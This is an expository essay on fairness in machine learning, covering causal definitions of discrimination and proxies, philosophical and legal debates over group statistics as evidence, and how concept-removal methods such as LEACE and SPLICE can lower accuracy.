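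Two invented departments show how this can happen. Department E admits 60% of its applicants and department H admits 20%, and neither pays any attention to sex. If 60% of the men and 37.5% of the women apply to E, the overall admission rates are

men: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%
women: 0.375 × 60% + 0.625 × 20% = 35%

If we accept department choice as a resolving variable, it explains the gap and leaves no grounds for complaint. But some departments may have been hostile to women and steered them away. The university would then have disadvantaged women through department choice, so that choice would not justify the gap. Kilbertus makes this point in a footnote to the thesis, calling it "a strong normative statement" to treat only the direct effect of gender on admission as discriminatory.

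The admission figures are the same in both readings, and so is the graph, because an arrow from gender to department choice can represent either free preference or hostility. Letters and interviews from the time might show whether departments were hostile. But people who agreed about that history could still disagree about the label. If schools had taught girls less mathematics, for example, no department would have done anything wrong, but the university would still have to decide whether to accept the result.

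### Suspect unless excused, or allowed unless forbidden

A model may use thousands of variables, and nobody will have an opinion about all of them. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore describe two default positions. In the skeptic viewpoint, every influence of the protected attribute is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. In the benevolent viewpoint, every influence is allowed unless it passes through a proxy.

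Under the skeptic's definition, a variable V exhibits unresolved discrimination if V is not itself resolving and some chain of arrows leads from the attribute to V without passing through a resolving variable. For example, a skeptical employer might forbid any influence of country of origin except through language skills that the job requires. A benevolent employer would allow that influence by default, perhaps forbidding only the use of names and accents.

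The choice of default matters most for features that nobody understands. Marks and colleagues removed every latent they judged irrelevant to profession, which is close to the skeptic's policy. Under the benevolent policy, an inspector would remove only latents that were recognisably about gender. If a latent responds to an obscure pattern that is more common in biographies of women, the skeptic removes it, but the benevolent inspector keeps it, along with any other proxy for gender that is not recognisable as one.

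### What observed data cannot detect

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving, no test based only on a model's answers, the attribute, the other features and the true outcomes can determine in general whether the model shows unresolved discrimination. This holds even for the most accurate possible predictor.

Their proof describes two worlds that produce identical data. In both, A marks which of two groups a person belongs to and is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Y is the outcome, also 1 or −1, for example whether the person succeeds in a job. As in the reward models, σ turns a number into a probability.

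World 1:
X₁ = A + 1 + noise with probability σ(2A), otherwise A − 1 + noise
Y = 1 with probability σ(2X₁)
X₂ = X₁ − A

World 2:
Y = 1 with probability σ(2A)
X₂ = Y + noise
X₁ = A + X₂

In the first world, group membership affects a skill X₁, and only the skill affects success. In the second, group membership affects success directly, perhaps because colleagues help one group and obstruct the other. In this second world, X₂ is a record of the person's success, and X₁ is that record with group membership added.

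We can calculate that in both worlds 88% of the group with A = 1 succeed, compared with 12% of the other group. A person with X₁ = 1 has an 88% chance of success in both worlds, whichever group they belong to. Every other statistic matches too. The best predictor also gives each person the same score in both worlds, although it uses X₁ in the first and adds A to X₂ in the second.

Suppose we accept X₁ as resolving. In the first world, all of the group's influence on the score passes through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the second, the influence reaches the score without passing through X₁, so there is. Someone who has only the data can't tell which world they are in.

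The second world depends on an exact coincidence, in which A affects Y directly but tells us nothing more about Y once we know X₁. Analysts often assume that such coincidences don't occur, and under that assumption data can sometimes reveal unresolved discrimination despite the theorem. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that exact cancellations are not so strange in this field, because people who design fair predictors create them on purpose.

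### Why a proxy may have to stay in the model

Their own method for removing a proxy's influence relies on such a cancellation. Let A be the protected attribute, P a proxy, X another feature and R the model's score, with

X = aA + bP + noise
R = cP + dX

For example, A might be ethnic origin, P how familiar the applicant's name sounds to employers, and X years spent in senior jobs. Past employers promoted people with familiar names sooner, so P affects X. Kilbertus and colleagues say that R exhibits no proxy discrimination if setting P to different values makes no difference to the distribution of scores:

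P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

Substituting the equation for X into the equation for R gives

R = (c + db)P + d(aA + noise)

For the proxy to have no influence on the score, c + db must be 0, so c = −db. With b = 0.5 and d = 2, c must be −1. The table shows the results for a person for whom aA + noise is 3.

| P set to | X | Score with P deleted, 2X | Score with P kept, 2X − P |
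|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Deleting the name from the inputs does not remove its influence on the other features, X, because people with familiar names still have longer records in senior jobs. A model that takes the name as an input can subtract this advantage. Deleting a proxy such as the name is enough only when the proxy does not affect any of the other features.

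Predicting X from P by ordinary regression and subtracting the prediction fails if A affects both. Suppose a = 1 and P = A + noise, where A and the noise have equal variance. Because P also carries information about A, the regression slope of X on P is 1, although the true effect is 0.5. The adjusted feature is X − P, and a score of 2(X − P) falls by 1 whenever we raise P by 1. Deleting P made the score rise by 1, so the bias is equally large in the opposite direction. The adjusted feature is also uncorrelated with P, so a linear probe would not detect the proxy. Concept removal that only makes a proxy undetectable to such a probe could leave the same kind of bias.

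Ablating a latent changes later computations that use it, but it can't undo what the proxy did earlier, in the network's previous layers or in the world. If an inspector ablates the latent for an applicant's name, the latent for seniority remains, and it still reflects how employers treated people with that name. Cancelling this influence would mean keeping the name latent, estimating b and giving the latent an offsetting weight. SHIFT only lets the inspector keep or remove a latent, and retraining the last layer with the latent at zero can't supply the offset. The passages that activate a latent therefore don't reveal whether the model uses it to discriminate or to correct for past discrimination.

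A still influences the score after the cancellation. With a = 1, the score is 2A plus noise. The benevolent viewpoint permits this because the influence does not pass through the proxy. To remove it, a skeptic would have to give the model A itself, with a weight of −2. Kilbertus and colleagues find a similar problem when some influence passes through a resolving variable E and then through X. In their linear example, a model without access to A can avoid the unresolved influence only by dropping X, which also discards the permitted influence that reached X through E.

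### Judging each path

Labeling a whole variable acceptable or unacceptable is too coarse if both kinds of influence pass through it. For example, women's choice of department may reflect their interests and also departments' hostility toward them. Path-specific fairness instead applies the label to each causal path from the protected attribute to the decision. A path-specific effect is the change in the decision when the attribute changes along the chosen paths but keeps its old value along all the others.

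The simplest case is the direct effect. If Berkeley's applicants had applied to the same departments and only the sex written on their forms had been changed, any difference in admissions would come from the arrow that goes directly from sex to admission. This effect is zero in the invented departments above.

We can separate interests from hostility by adding career objectives to the graph, with an arrow from gender to objectives and another from objectives to department choice. The university might accept the path through objectives but reject the direct path from gender to department choice. Suppose hostility accounted for half the difference in where men and women applied. Without it, 48.75% of the women would have applied to department E, and the university would have admitted 39.5% of all the women. So 4.5 points of the 9-point gap would be objectionable, even though neither department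 treated its own applicants differently by gender.

Kilbertus and colleagues regard judging every path as the more complete approach but call it "tedious in practice". If each of ten intermediate variables can affect all the later ones, there are 1,024 paths from the attribute to the decision. The effects along these paths can also be impossible to calculate. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, explain that two models can share the same graph and observed data but imply different effects, particularly when hidden variables affect several of the visible ones. In that case, knowing which paths are unfair would not be enough to measure the unfairness.

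### Whether sex can be separated from its effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the graphs themselves. A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that we could change without altering the others. The Berkeley graph has a node for sex, with arrows to department choice and admission, so it assumes that sex exists as a trait on its own and then affects where people apply.

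Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to explain what is wrong with assuming modularity. If a graph had "Catholic" and "attends Sunday Mass" as separate nodes joined by an arrow, modularity would let us move every Catholic from Sunday Mass to a Saturday synagogue service and keep everything else about Catholicism the same. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They call such a relation constitutive, whereas a causal relation holds between things that exist independently.

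They argue that sex is similar, because its social meaning consists partly of facts such as which subjects people associate with men. They compare sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people for having attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but this would not be the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social significance. If society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become more like sex discrimination. So the patterns that the graph shows as effects of sex are part of what makes sex discrimination a special wrong.

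If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, drawing the graph already involves a moral position. Someone who draws department choice as an effect of sex, rather than part of it, has decided that a university can act on department choice without acting on sex. They say we would still need a moral theory to decide when acting on department choice is wrong, and they propose diagrams of what a social category consists of as a starting point for that debate.

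Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument works best against large hypothetical changes. Researchers sometimes ask how race would affect people if Black families had the same distribution of income and neighbourhoods as white families. Being Black would mean something different in that world, so we may learn little from the answer about discrimination in ours. The argument is weaker against small changes to one person's application. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic may never go to Mass, and we can likewise change the name on one résumé without changing what race means in society. They still think most people misinterpret such experiments as isolating the effect of race.

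Other theorists have tried to keep causal models by changing what counts as the cause. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that experiments with names are widely considered the best way to detect discrimination. It describes proposals that the cause is the employer's perception of race, one of the several constituents of race, or a signal of gender, and argues that none of them deals adequately with the modularity problem. The paper instead treats race as a high-level summary of many lower-level features. Analysts then have to state which features make up race in their model, and others can challenge that list.

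An inspector of latents also has to draw this boundary. A latent for nursing might count as partly about gender, because nursing is associated with women in the biographies much as mathematics is associated with men. That is no reason to remove "RN" from a classifier of professions, since a male nurse is a nurse on any account of gender. The boundary is harder to draw for a latent such as "has children" in a tool that recommends people for promotion. Someone could see parenthood as an effect of a personal choice, or as a large part of how employers have treated women as women.

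### What makes something a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues let the user choose the proxies, but philosophers and lawyers have asked what would make the choice correct. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls this question the hard proxy problem. The law professor Deborah Hellman (2025), in *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, compares several answers using two examples. In one, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, but the insurer's algorithm uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the other, a bank's algorithm isn't given applicants' race but uses their postcodes, and so disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers.

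The table applies four accounts to these examples and to "RN" in the biographies.

| A feature is a proxy if | Support group, for genetic risk | Postcode, for race | "RN", for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| it correlates with the attribute and influences the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the attribute | Yes | No | No |
| past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Probably not | Yes | Depends on the history |
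| the decision-maker chose it in order to select by the attribute | No | No | No |

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the broadest account, defining a proxy as a correlate of a protected class that causally influences a system's output. Researchers can test for this without making moral judgments about individual features. But most nurses are women, so the definition would count "RN" as a proxy for gender, along with almost any evidence of a profession in which one sex is more common. Someone would still have to decide which proxies to remove.

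Hellman attributes the narrower statistical account to the law professors Prince and Schwarcz. The account fits the support group well, because membership would not predict future insurance claims if it weren't related to genetic risk. It does not cover the postcode, which also predicts repayment through wealth and income. However, Prince and Schwarcz's own wording is broader than the version Hellman criticises. They require only that a practice's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its unequal effect on the protected group, so the postcode could be a proxy if some of its predictive power comes from race.

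Johnson rejects both correlation and intention as tests of whether a feature is a proxy. According to York University's news site, YFile, which summarised one of Johnson's talks, a feature represents a protected attribute only if it depends constitutively on discriminatory practices. As Hellman presents the published version, a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain "initiated by acts of discrimination" against the protected group. The feature need not correlate with the attribute today. This explains why postcodes seem objectionable where lenders and landlords once segregated neighbourhoods by race. Hellman replies that Johnson's account probably fails to count the Facebook group as a proxy, since people with a genetic disease would want to support one another even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

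On Johnson's account, whether a feature is a proxy would be a historical fact, which an inspector could investigate and get wrong. But the account may count too many features as proxies. If other professions had shut women out and so pushed them into nursing, past discrimination would partly explain whom "RN" picks out. The account would need a threshold for how much of the explanation must come from discrimination before a feature counts as a proxy.

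The narrowest test, which Hellman finds in American constitutional law, counts a feature as a proxy only if someone chose it intending to select by the protected attribute. Hardly any feature that a model learns by itself would qualify, since nobody chose it for that reason.

Hellman doubts that examples can show which account is right, because people use the word "proxy" in all these ways. Hellman thinks that when we ask whether something is a proxy, we want to know whether to treat it as if it were the protected attribute. Johnson aims for a descriptive theory but counts a feeling that a case is "morally dubious" as evidence that it involves a proxy, so Hellman suspects that the theory actually tracks moral judgments. This criticism is fair but limited, because a descriptive theory can start from moral reactions and still identify a real difference between the cases.

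On Hellman's view, whether a decision uses a proxy for a protected attribute depends on what discrimination is and why certain attributes have special protection. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a reason but unconsciously rates a Black applicant lower and hires a white one. Jack has discriminated by race if it is enough that race caused the worse treatment, but not if discrimination requires him to treat race as a reason. A model has no reasons of its own in the relevant sense, so on the second view it would hardly ever use a proxy unless a person told it to.

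Hellman favours the causal view and thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. A feature should then count as a proxy if using it conveys a similar message. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's question also becomes less pressing in some cases. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, we can condemn this as disability discrimination without first deciding whether wheelchair use is part of disability or a proxy for it. In Hellman's view, using a proxy is not always wrong, but it needs the same strong justification as using the attribute itself.

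An inspector examining a latent for paediatrics in a tool that ranks surgeons would need different evidence under each of these accounts. Under Johnson's, the inspector would have to find out whether hospitals had kept women out of other specialties, and under Hellman's, whether marking down paediatric surgeons demeans women. The inspector could not answer either question from the passages that activate the latent.

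## Accurate group statistics and the treatment of individuals

People who decide that a feature is a proxy for sex or race must still explain why an accurate statistic about a group shouldn't count against its members. Suppose a feature predicts the label, will keep predicting it, and contains no measurement error. A police force or an insurer that uses it will make fewer mistakes, but many people will still object. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 67% of respondents said police may never treat race as a predictor of crime when deciding which motorists to stop. Mogensen adds that philosophers have yet to explain fully what makes such profiling wrong.

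### Probable, but not enough for a verdict

A version of this problem also arises in legal cases that don't involve race. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagines a driver who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi and breaks both legs. It was too dark to see the taxi's colour. Red Cab ran six of every ten taxis in town that night and Green Cab ran the rest, so the probability that Red Cab was responsible is 0.6. A civil court needs only a probability above one half, yet most people feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay.

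A higher probability doesn't remove the unease. In Thomson's second case, Tice fires 95 pellets at Summers, Simonson independently fires five at him, and a single pellet kills Summers. The probability that Tice fired it is 0.95. Over two thirds of the judges in a survey that Thomson cites put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 0.95 or lower. It still seems wrong to convict Tice of murder, and not just attempted murder, on this evidence.

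Thomson suggests that people find the evidence in these cases lacking because it has no causal connection to the fact it is supposed to prove. If a witness said the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would help explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection to the accident.

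Thomson accepts that statistics can be evidence about an individual case. Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant, and the racial make-up of its workforce differs sharply from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both facts, so Thomson counts the workforce figures as evidence about the rejection.

Eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics, so the causal link must matter for some reason other than making guilt more probable. Thomson argues that a jury that convicts Tice because of the pellet count is right only by luck, if at all. If a friend holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, someone who believes the friend will lose is probably right but doesn't know it. Someone who knows that the seller tore up the friend's ticket stub before the draw is in a better position, because the torn stub guarantees the loss. Thomson sympathises with the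 view that a just verdict needs evidence that guarantees guilt in the same way.

Thomson's test works less well for group statistics than for taxis. If young men crash more often partly because of something about being a young man, then sex and age are causally connected to the crashes, and an insurer could use both and pass the test.

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) reject the causal theory of knowledge they find in Thomson's account. They ask what the court would have concluded if the truth had been different. A person's belief is sensitive if they would most probably not have held it if it had been false.

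Their main example compares two kinds of evidence that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In one case, the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. In the other, a witness who is right 70% of the time identifies the bus as one of theirs. Courts accept the witness but typically refuse to rely on the market share. We can calculate what would happen over 100 accidents if the court always followed the evidence, assuming in the witness case that half the buses are Blue Bus's.

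| | Market share | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Findings against Blue Bus | 100 | 50 |
| Share of those findings that are wrong | 30% | 30% |
| Accidents caused by other companies | 30 | 50 |
| Share of those blamed on Blue Bus | 100% | 30% |

A finding against Blue Bus is equally likely to be right in both columns, but under the market-share rule, the court blames Blue Bus for every accident another company causes. The same applies to John, a spectator at an event where only ten of 1,000 people bought tickets. If a court convicts him because 99% of the crowd sneaked in, it would have convicted him even if he had paid.

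Sensitivity explains the unease better than Thomson's causal link does, but Enoch and colleagues deny that it gives courts a good enough reason to exclude statistics. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children, either one that convicts only when the court knows the defendant is guilty or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first, they argue, would be a kind of "epistemological fetishism". They defend the law's caution by appealing to incentives, since John has no reason to buy a ticket if the court will convict him for what the rest of the crowd did. *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019) restates their doubts about letting theories of knowledge determine legal policy.

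According to the argument from incentives, insurers have a reason to prefer a driver's accident record to the driver's sex, because only using the record rewards careful driving. Doctors have no such reason to ignore a patient's age, since patients can't change their age to get a better diagnosis. This matches what most people think about the two cases. But the argument makes the objection to group statistics depend on their effects on behaviour, and many people who oppose racial profiling would say that profiling wrongs the people police stop, whatever incentives it creates.

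### Gendler's dilemma

The historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's few black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were black. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) points out that the woman had at least not ignored the base rate, meaning how common a property is in a group.

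People who ignore base rates make mistakes. Gendler takes an example from a CIA handbook, in which a pilot identifies an attacking plane as Cambodian. The pilot is right 80% of the time, but 85% of the planes in the area are Vietnamese. Out of 100 planes, the pilot will correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. The probability that this plane is Cambodian is therefore 12/29, or 41%.

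According to Gendler, people who reject racism but live in a society structured by race face a dilemma. They can fail to take in facts about how groups differ, and reason worse as a result. Or they can take in those facts, and then use mental effort to suppress the associations that come with them. Both problems are epistemic, meaning they affect how well people think and what they know. But Gendler also writes that living in such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". Later philosophers have concentrated on this conflict between ethics and accuracy. Puddifoot (2019) describes it as a choice in which responding in an egalitarian way means making judgments that don't reflect how traits are distributed.

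Gendler's evidence that people ignore base rates comes from a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Participants accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighbourhoods, but many, especially liberals, changed their minds when they learned that the risk was correlated with race. This need not be irrational, since Gendler allows that someone could consider the base rate and then decline to act on it, on the grounds that white privilege produced the correlation and fairness requires spreading the risk.

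The evidence that suppressing associations is harmful is weaker. In the experiments that Gendler describes, white students did worse on a test of self-control after talking to a Black experimenter than after talking to a white one. Gendler attributes this to mental depletion from the effort of suppressing associations. In 2016, however, researchers at 23 laboratories looked for depletion of this general kind and found almost no sign of it. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) argues that people can in any case avoid such harm by changing their surroundings so that nothing activates the associations.

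The Cosmos Club case is also a poor example of accurate reasoning. Franklin told the woman that all the attendants were in uniform, and he was not. Hardly any of the black men in the club without a uniform can have been staff, so she relied on one statistic when a much better one was available. Bolinger notes in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* that a person belongs to many groups, and each gives a different probability.

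Looking for a more specific statistic is good practice, but sometimes there isn't one. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, describes a consultant who visits a firm where nobody wears a uniform and almost every female employee is an administrative assistant. The consultant sees a woman in the corridor and, knowing nothing else about her, concludes that she is an administrative assistant.

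### Do moral stakes raise the evidence needed for belief?

Some philosophers think the consultant's belief is irrational as well as offensive. They defend moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. On this view, a person needs more evidence for a belief that might wrong someone. If these philosophers are right, Gendler's conflict largely disappears, because a belief that wrongs someone will often be irrational too.

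Bolinger's version starts from the costs of a mistake. To accept a claim is to take it for granted when deciding what to do. In the simplest case, acting on the claim gains b if it is true and costs c if it is false, and not acting has no cost. With a probability P that the claim is true, acting is worthwhile only if

P × b > (1 − P) × c, which means P > c / (b + c)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, any probability above 0.5 is enough. If a mistake would be 99 times as bad as the gain is good, the probability has to exceed 0.99. The woman at the Cosmos Club stood to gain only a little convenience. Bolinger points out that Black Americans face the same mistake again and again, and that together these mistakes limit their opportunities. Adding to that pattern is a greater wrong than making an isolated error, even though the mistake may look trivial.

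Bolinger's account allows the same assumption when a mistake would do no harm. A guest who wants a drink may walk towards Franklin assuming he is staff, knowing that the lack of a name badge would reveal any mistake before either of them speaks. The account also explains why a uniform differs from skin colour. If Franklin had come to a costume party dressed as a waiter, he would have had little reason to complain about being asked to fetch a coat.

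Sarah Moss, another defender of moral encroachment, proposes a moral "rule of consideration", by which anyone forming a belief about a person should keep in mind that the person may be an exception. The consultant's statistic can't rule out that possibility, however high the percentage. Philosophie.ch (2022) summarizes a similar model, in which this duty comes from a right to be judged on one's own merits. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, rejects the account of legal proof that Moss builds on the rule.

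In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu describes a waiter, Spencer, who cites studies showing that black diners tip less on average and expects the black diner in his section to tip badly. Basu argues that Spencer wrongs the diner by believing this, even if he serves everyone equally well. Basu and Mark Schroeder hold that a belief that wrongs someone is never epistemically justified. In *A Case against Radical Moral Encroachment*, von Kirchbach (2024) argues against this view and contrasts it with more moderate ones, on which such a belief needs more evidence but can still be justified.

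The obvious objection is that Spencer's duty to be fair is not evidence of how much the diner will tip. Gardiner defends evidentialism, the view that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified, and argues that we can still criticise such beliefs morally by looking at the wider understanding they belong to. Others say that Spencer does wrong only if he acts on the belief, for example by giving worse service. *Profiling, neutrality, and social equality* takes a position in between, that the moral failure is the decision not to suspend judgment. On this view, we can criticise Spencer before he acts and still judge the belief itself by the evidence.

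The objection is strong for predictive models, because most of them produce probabilities. A bank can estimate that a loan has a 10% chance of default without believing that the borrower will default. It should base that estimate on evidence, then use moral standards to decide what it may do with the estimate. Bolinger's reasoning still applies to that decision, because the bank has to decide how sure it must be before turning someone away.

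However, a bank can demand more evidence without ablating a feature. If the stakes are high, it can ask for more documents or require a higher probability of default before it refuses a loan. The best argument for removal here is that a score combines all the model's information, so a loan officer who wants more than a group statistic can't tell how much of the score comes from the applicant's group and how much from the applicant's payments. Removing the group feature would help, but so would reporting the score both with and without that feature.

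### The right to be treated as an individual

A more direct argument against using group statistics appeals to a right:

1. Everyone has a right to be treated as an individual.
2. Judging a person by a statistic about a group fails to treat that person as an individual.
3. So judging a person by a group statistic violates a right, even if the statistic is accurate.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objected in 2011 that all prediction relies on generalisation. An employer who hires the applicant with the best exam results relies on how earlier applicants with good results turned out. If the second premise rules out every such inference, nobody can make predictions about anyone. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. On that reading, the second premise is false, and an insurer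 who ignores a driver's sex treats the driver less as an individual than one who considers it along with the other relevant information.

Enoch and colleagues also doubt that some evidence is "about the individual" and some is not. A company's market share and a witness's testimony are both evidence about the particular bus, so the phrase only renames the problem.

Thomson had already considered the claim that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since we may trust a witness only because similar witnesses have usually been right. But those statistics support a causal claim, that the taxi looked red because it was red, and Red Cab's share of the taxis does not. Generalisations can therefore differ in kind even if all evidence depends on them. Still, Thomson's distinction does not justify the second premise, because exam results and group membership can both have causal connections to how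 someone will do a job.

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has reformulated the right to be treated as an individual in terms of respect for autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. In his account, this right requires two things. We must give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has used that capacity, when it is relevant and reasonably available. We must also not predict the person's choices in a way that disparages their ability to choose for themselves. In a 1994 passage that Gardiner quotes, the legal scholar Jody Armour made a similar complaint about predictions that reduce people to "predictable objects".

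This version survives Lippert-Rasmussen's objection because it allows generalisation. It also explains why people mind less when an employer judges them by their exam results, because those results partly reflect their own choices. But it forbids less than opponents of profiling might hope. An insurer who considers both a driver's sex and a driver's record gives weight to the driver's choices, and a new driver has no record to weigh. The first requirement is therefore a reason to add evidence about people's choices, and only the second could be a reason to remove a group statistic.

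Autonomy also doesn't explain every case. Hellman gives the example of a law that forbids life insurers to use genetic information, which predicts illness rather than choices. An insurer could respect applicants as people who run their own lives and still charge more to those with a dangerous gene. The best reason for such a law is probably that people should not pay more because of bad luck, which is a claim about fairness in sharing risks.

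### Not evidence, or evidence that should not count

The arguments above disagree about why some group statistics should not count, but none of them requires the statistics to be false. Two different complaints about a feature are therefore possible. One is that the feature is not evidence. If Y is the label, F is the feature and X is everything else the model knows, F is evidence about Y when

P(Y | F, X) ≠ P(Y | X)

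among the people on whom someone will use the model. The other complaint is that the feature is evidence but inadmissible, because using it would wrong someone.

Lawyers are used to this distinction, since a court can refuse to hear a confession that the police obtained by threats even if it is true. Courts also often exclude statistical evidence even when it makes a conclusion as probable as individual evidence would, according to *Sense and “sensitivity”*, a 2015 article on the debate. Enoch and colleagues admit that excluding it means losing "genuinely probative evidence", so they think the exclusion needs a justification.

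If the position of the metal marker on the X-rays is unrelated to pneumonia at a new hospital, a test on that hospital's patients would show this. But more data would only confirm that a dangerous gene is evidence of an early death, so anyone who wants to keep the gene out of an insurer's model has to argue that using it is unfair.

People use the word "spurious" for both statistical and moral objections, but it suggests a statistical one. Calling an accurate group statistic spurious therefore makes a moral objection look like a statistical finding. A critic can then respond by showing that the correlation is real, which does not answer the moral objection. An objection to racial profiling that relies on the statistics being wrong also fails wherever the statistics are right.

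In the biography experiment, gender was not evidence of profession within the balanced test set, so ablating the gender latents looked like correcting an error. But in ordinary biographies, gender is evidence whenever the rest of the text leaves the profession unclear. A recruiter who removes the gender latents is therefore excluding evidence and has to defend that choice on moral grounds.

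## How removing a feature can lower accuracy

Someone who excludes true evidence on moral grounds should expect the model to make more mistakes. But accuracy can also fall when the removed feature contained nothing that the other features lacked. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, list two causes that earlier researchers had found and add one of their own:

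- The core features are too noisy or incomplete to predict the label well, and the removed feature made up for this.
- The removal damaged the core features.
- The removal changed how the model treats kinds of cases that were missing from its training data.

A drop in accuracy looks the same whichever cause is behind it, but the remedies differ.

### Information that the core features lack

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) deliberately built an extreme case. The task was to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, to which Alavi added four marks (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating). Each mark matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network reached 99.2% accuracy on new photographs marked in the same way, but 0% on its worst group. Using the animals alone, a network could reach only about 73%. When Alavi trained the network to ignore all four marks, accuracy on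 the worst group rose to 70.9%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by roughly 26 points.

With just one mark, we can work out when such a trade is worth making. A model given both the animal and the mark does best in training by always following the mark, so its accuracy is the share of photographs on which the mark is right. Without the mark, its accuracy is 73%, so removal helps only if the mark is right on less than 73% of the photographs the model is used on. If the mark is right on 80% of them, the correlation has weakened a lot, but removing the mark still lowers accuracy by 7 points. More training data would not reverse this loss, because the missing information isn't in the pictures of the animals. The photograph of a match whose stick lies outside the frame is a natural example of this problem, since little but the flame is left to identify the match.

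In 2023, Eastwood and colleagues proposed a way to keep using unstable features. The model first labels cases from a new place using only its stable features. It then uses those provisional labels to learn how the unstable features relate to the label there. At a new hospital, for example, it could label X-rays by the lung tissue and then learn whether the position of the metal marker is related to pneumonia there. The method requires the stable and unstable features to be independent among patients with the same diagnosis, and someone must already have established which features are stable. It addresses the worry that a correlation will change, but not the objection to using gender even where the correlation holds.

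### Erasing part of the task along with the concept

Concept removal can damage core features because it finds the unwanted concept through correlations. If most nurses in a dataset are women, a probe trained to detect gender will partly detect nursing, and erasing what the probe found will erase some information about the profession. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) tries to prevent this by estimating one direction for the concept and one for the task at the same time, and requiring them to be at right angles. The method assumes that different features determine the two labels, so somebody must already have labelled both and judged them distinct.

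Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLICE with a stronger guarantee. Let x be the activations, z the concept to remove and y the task label. Methods such as LEACE multiply the activations by a matrix P chosen so that

P Cov(x, z) = 0

Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. When this condition holds, no linear probe can detect the concept. Many matrices satisfy it, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, whatever the task is. SPLICE adds a second condition,

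P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

which keeps the relationship between the activations and the task label as it was.

Suppose the activations consist of two uncorrelated numbers with equal variance, x₁ and x₂. Gender is correlated only with x₁, while profession is correlated with x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 3 to 4. LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), and SPLICE turns it into (0.75x₂, x₂). A classifier that computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ therefore outputs 4x₂ after LEACE and 6.25x₂ after SPLICE. The signal for profession is stronger after SPLICE, but in both cases it comes only from x₂, so any information x₁ carried about profession is lost.

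Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the classifier is linear and a developer retrains it without a penalty on large weights, every method that erases the same directions leads to the same predictions. SPLICE can lead to different predictions only if the developer uses such a penalty or doesn't retrain the classifier. Developers of language models usually can't retrain them because it is too expensive. For a small classifier, retraining the last layer, as SHIFT optionally does, may recover as much accuracy as SPLICE would.

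SPLICE also could not have been used on the ambiguous biographies. Every professor there is a man and every nurse a woman, so z and y are the same label. The two conditions then require P to both erase and preserve the same covariance. Someone would have to find data that includes male nurses or female professors, and say whether to keep gender or profession.

Researchers can also damage core features when they edit the inputs. One way to make a model ignore backgrounds is to replace them at random and train on the results. If an automatic editor sometimes changes the animal as well, the model learns that the animal doesn't matter. In a simplified mathematical model, Alavi calculates how many bad edits are tolerable. Let p be the probability that the core feature agrees with the label, and let ρ be the same probability for one shortcut that the edits leave alone. If a share δ of the edits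 reverse the core feature, its agreement with the label falls to

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

The trained model still gets the right answer where the shortcut misleads only if this number exceeds ρ, which means

δ < (p − ρ) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, the editor can spoil up to 12.5% of the pictures. If no shortcut remains, the limit is 50%.

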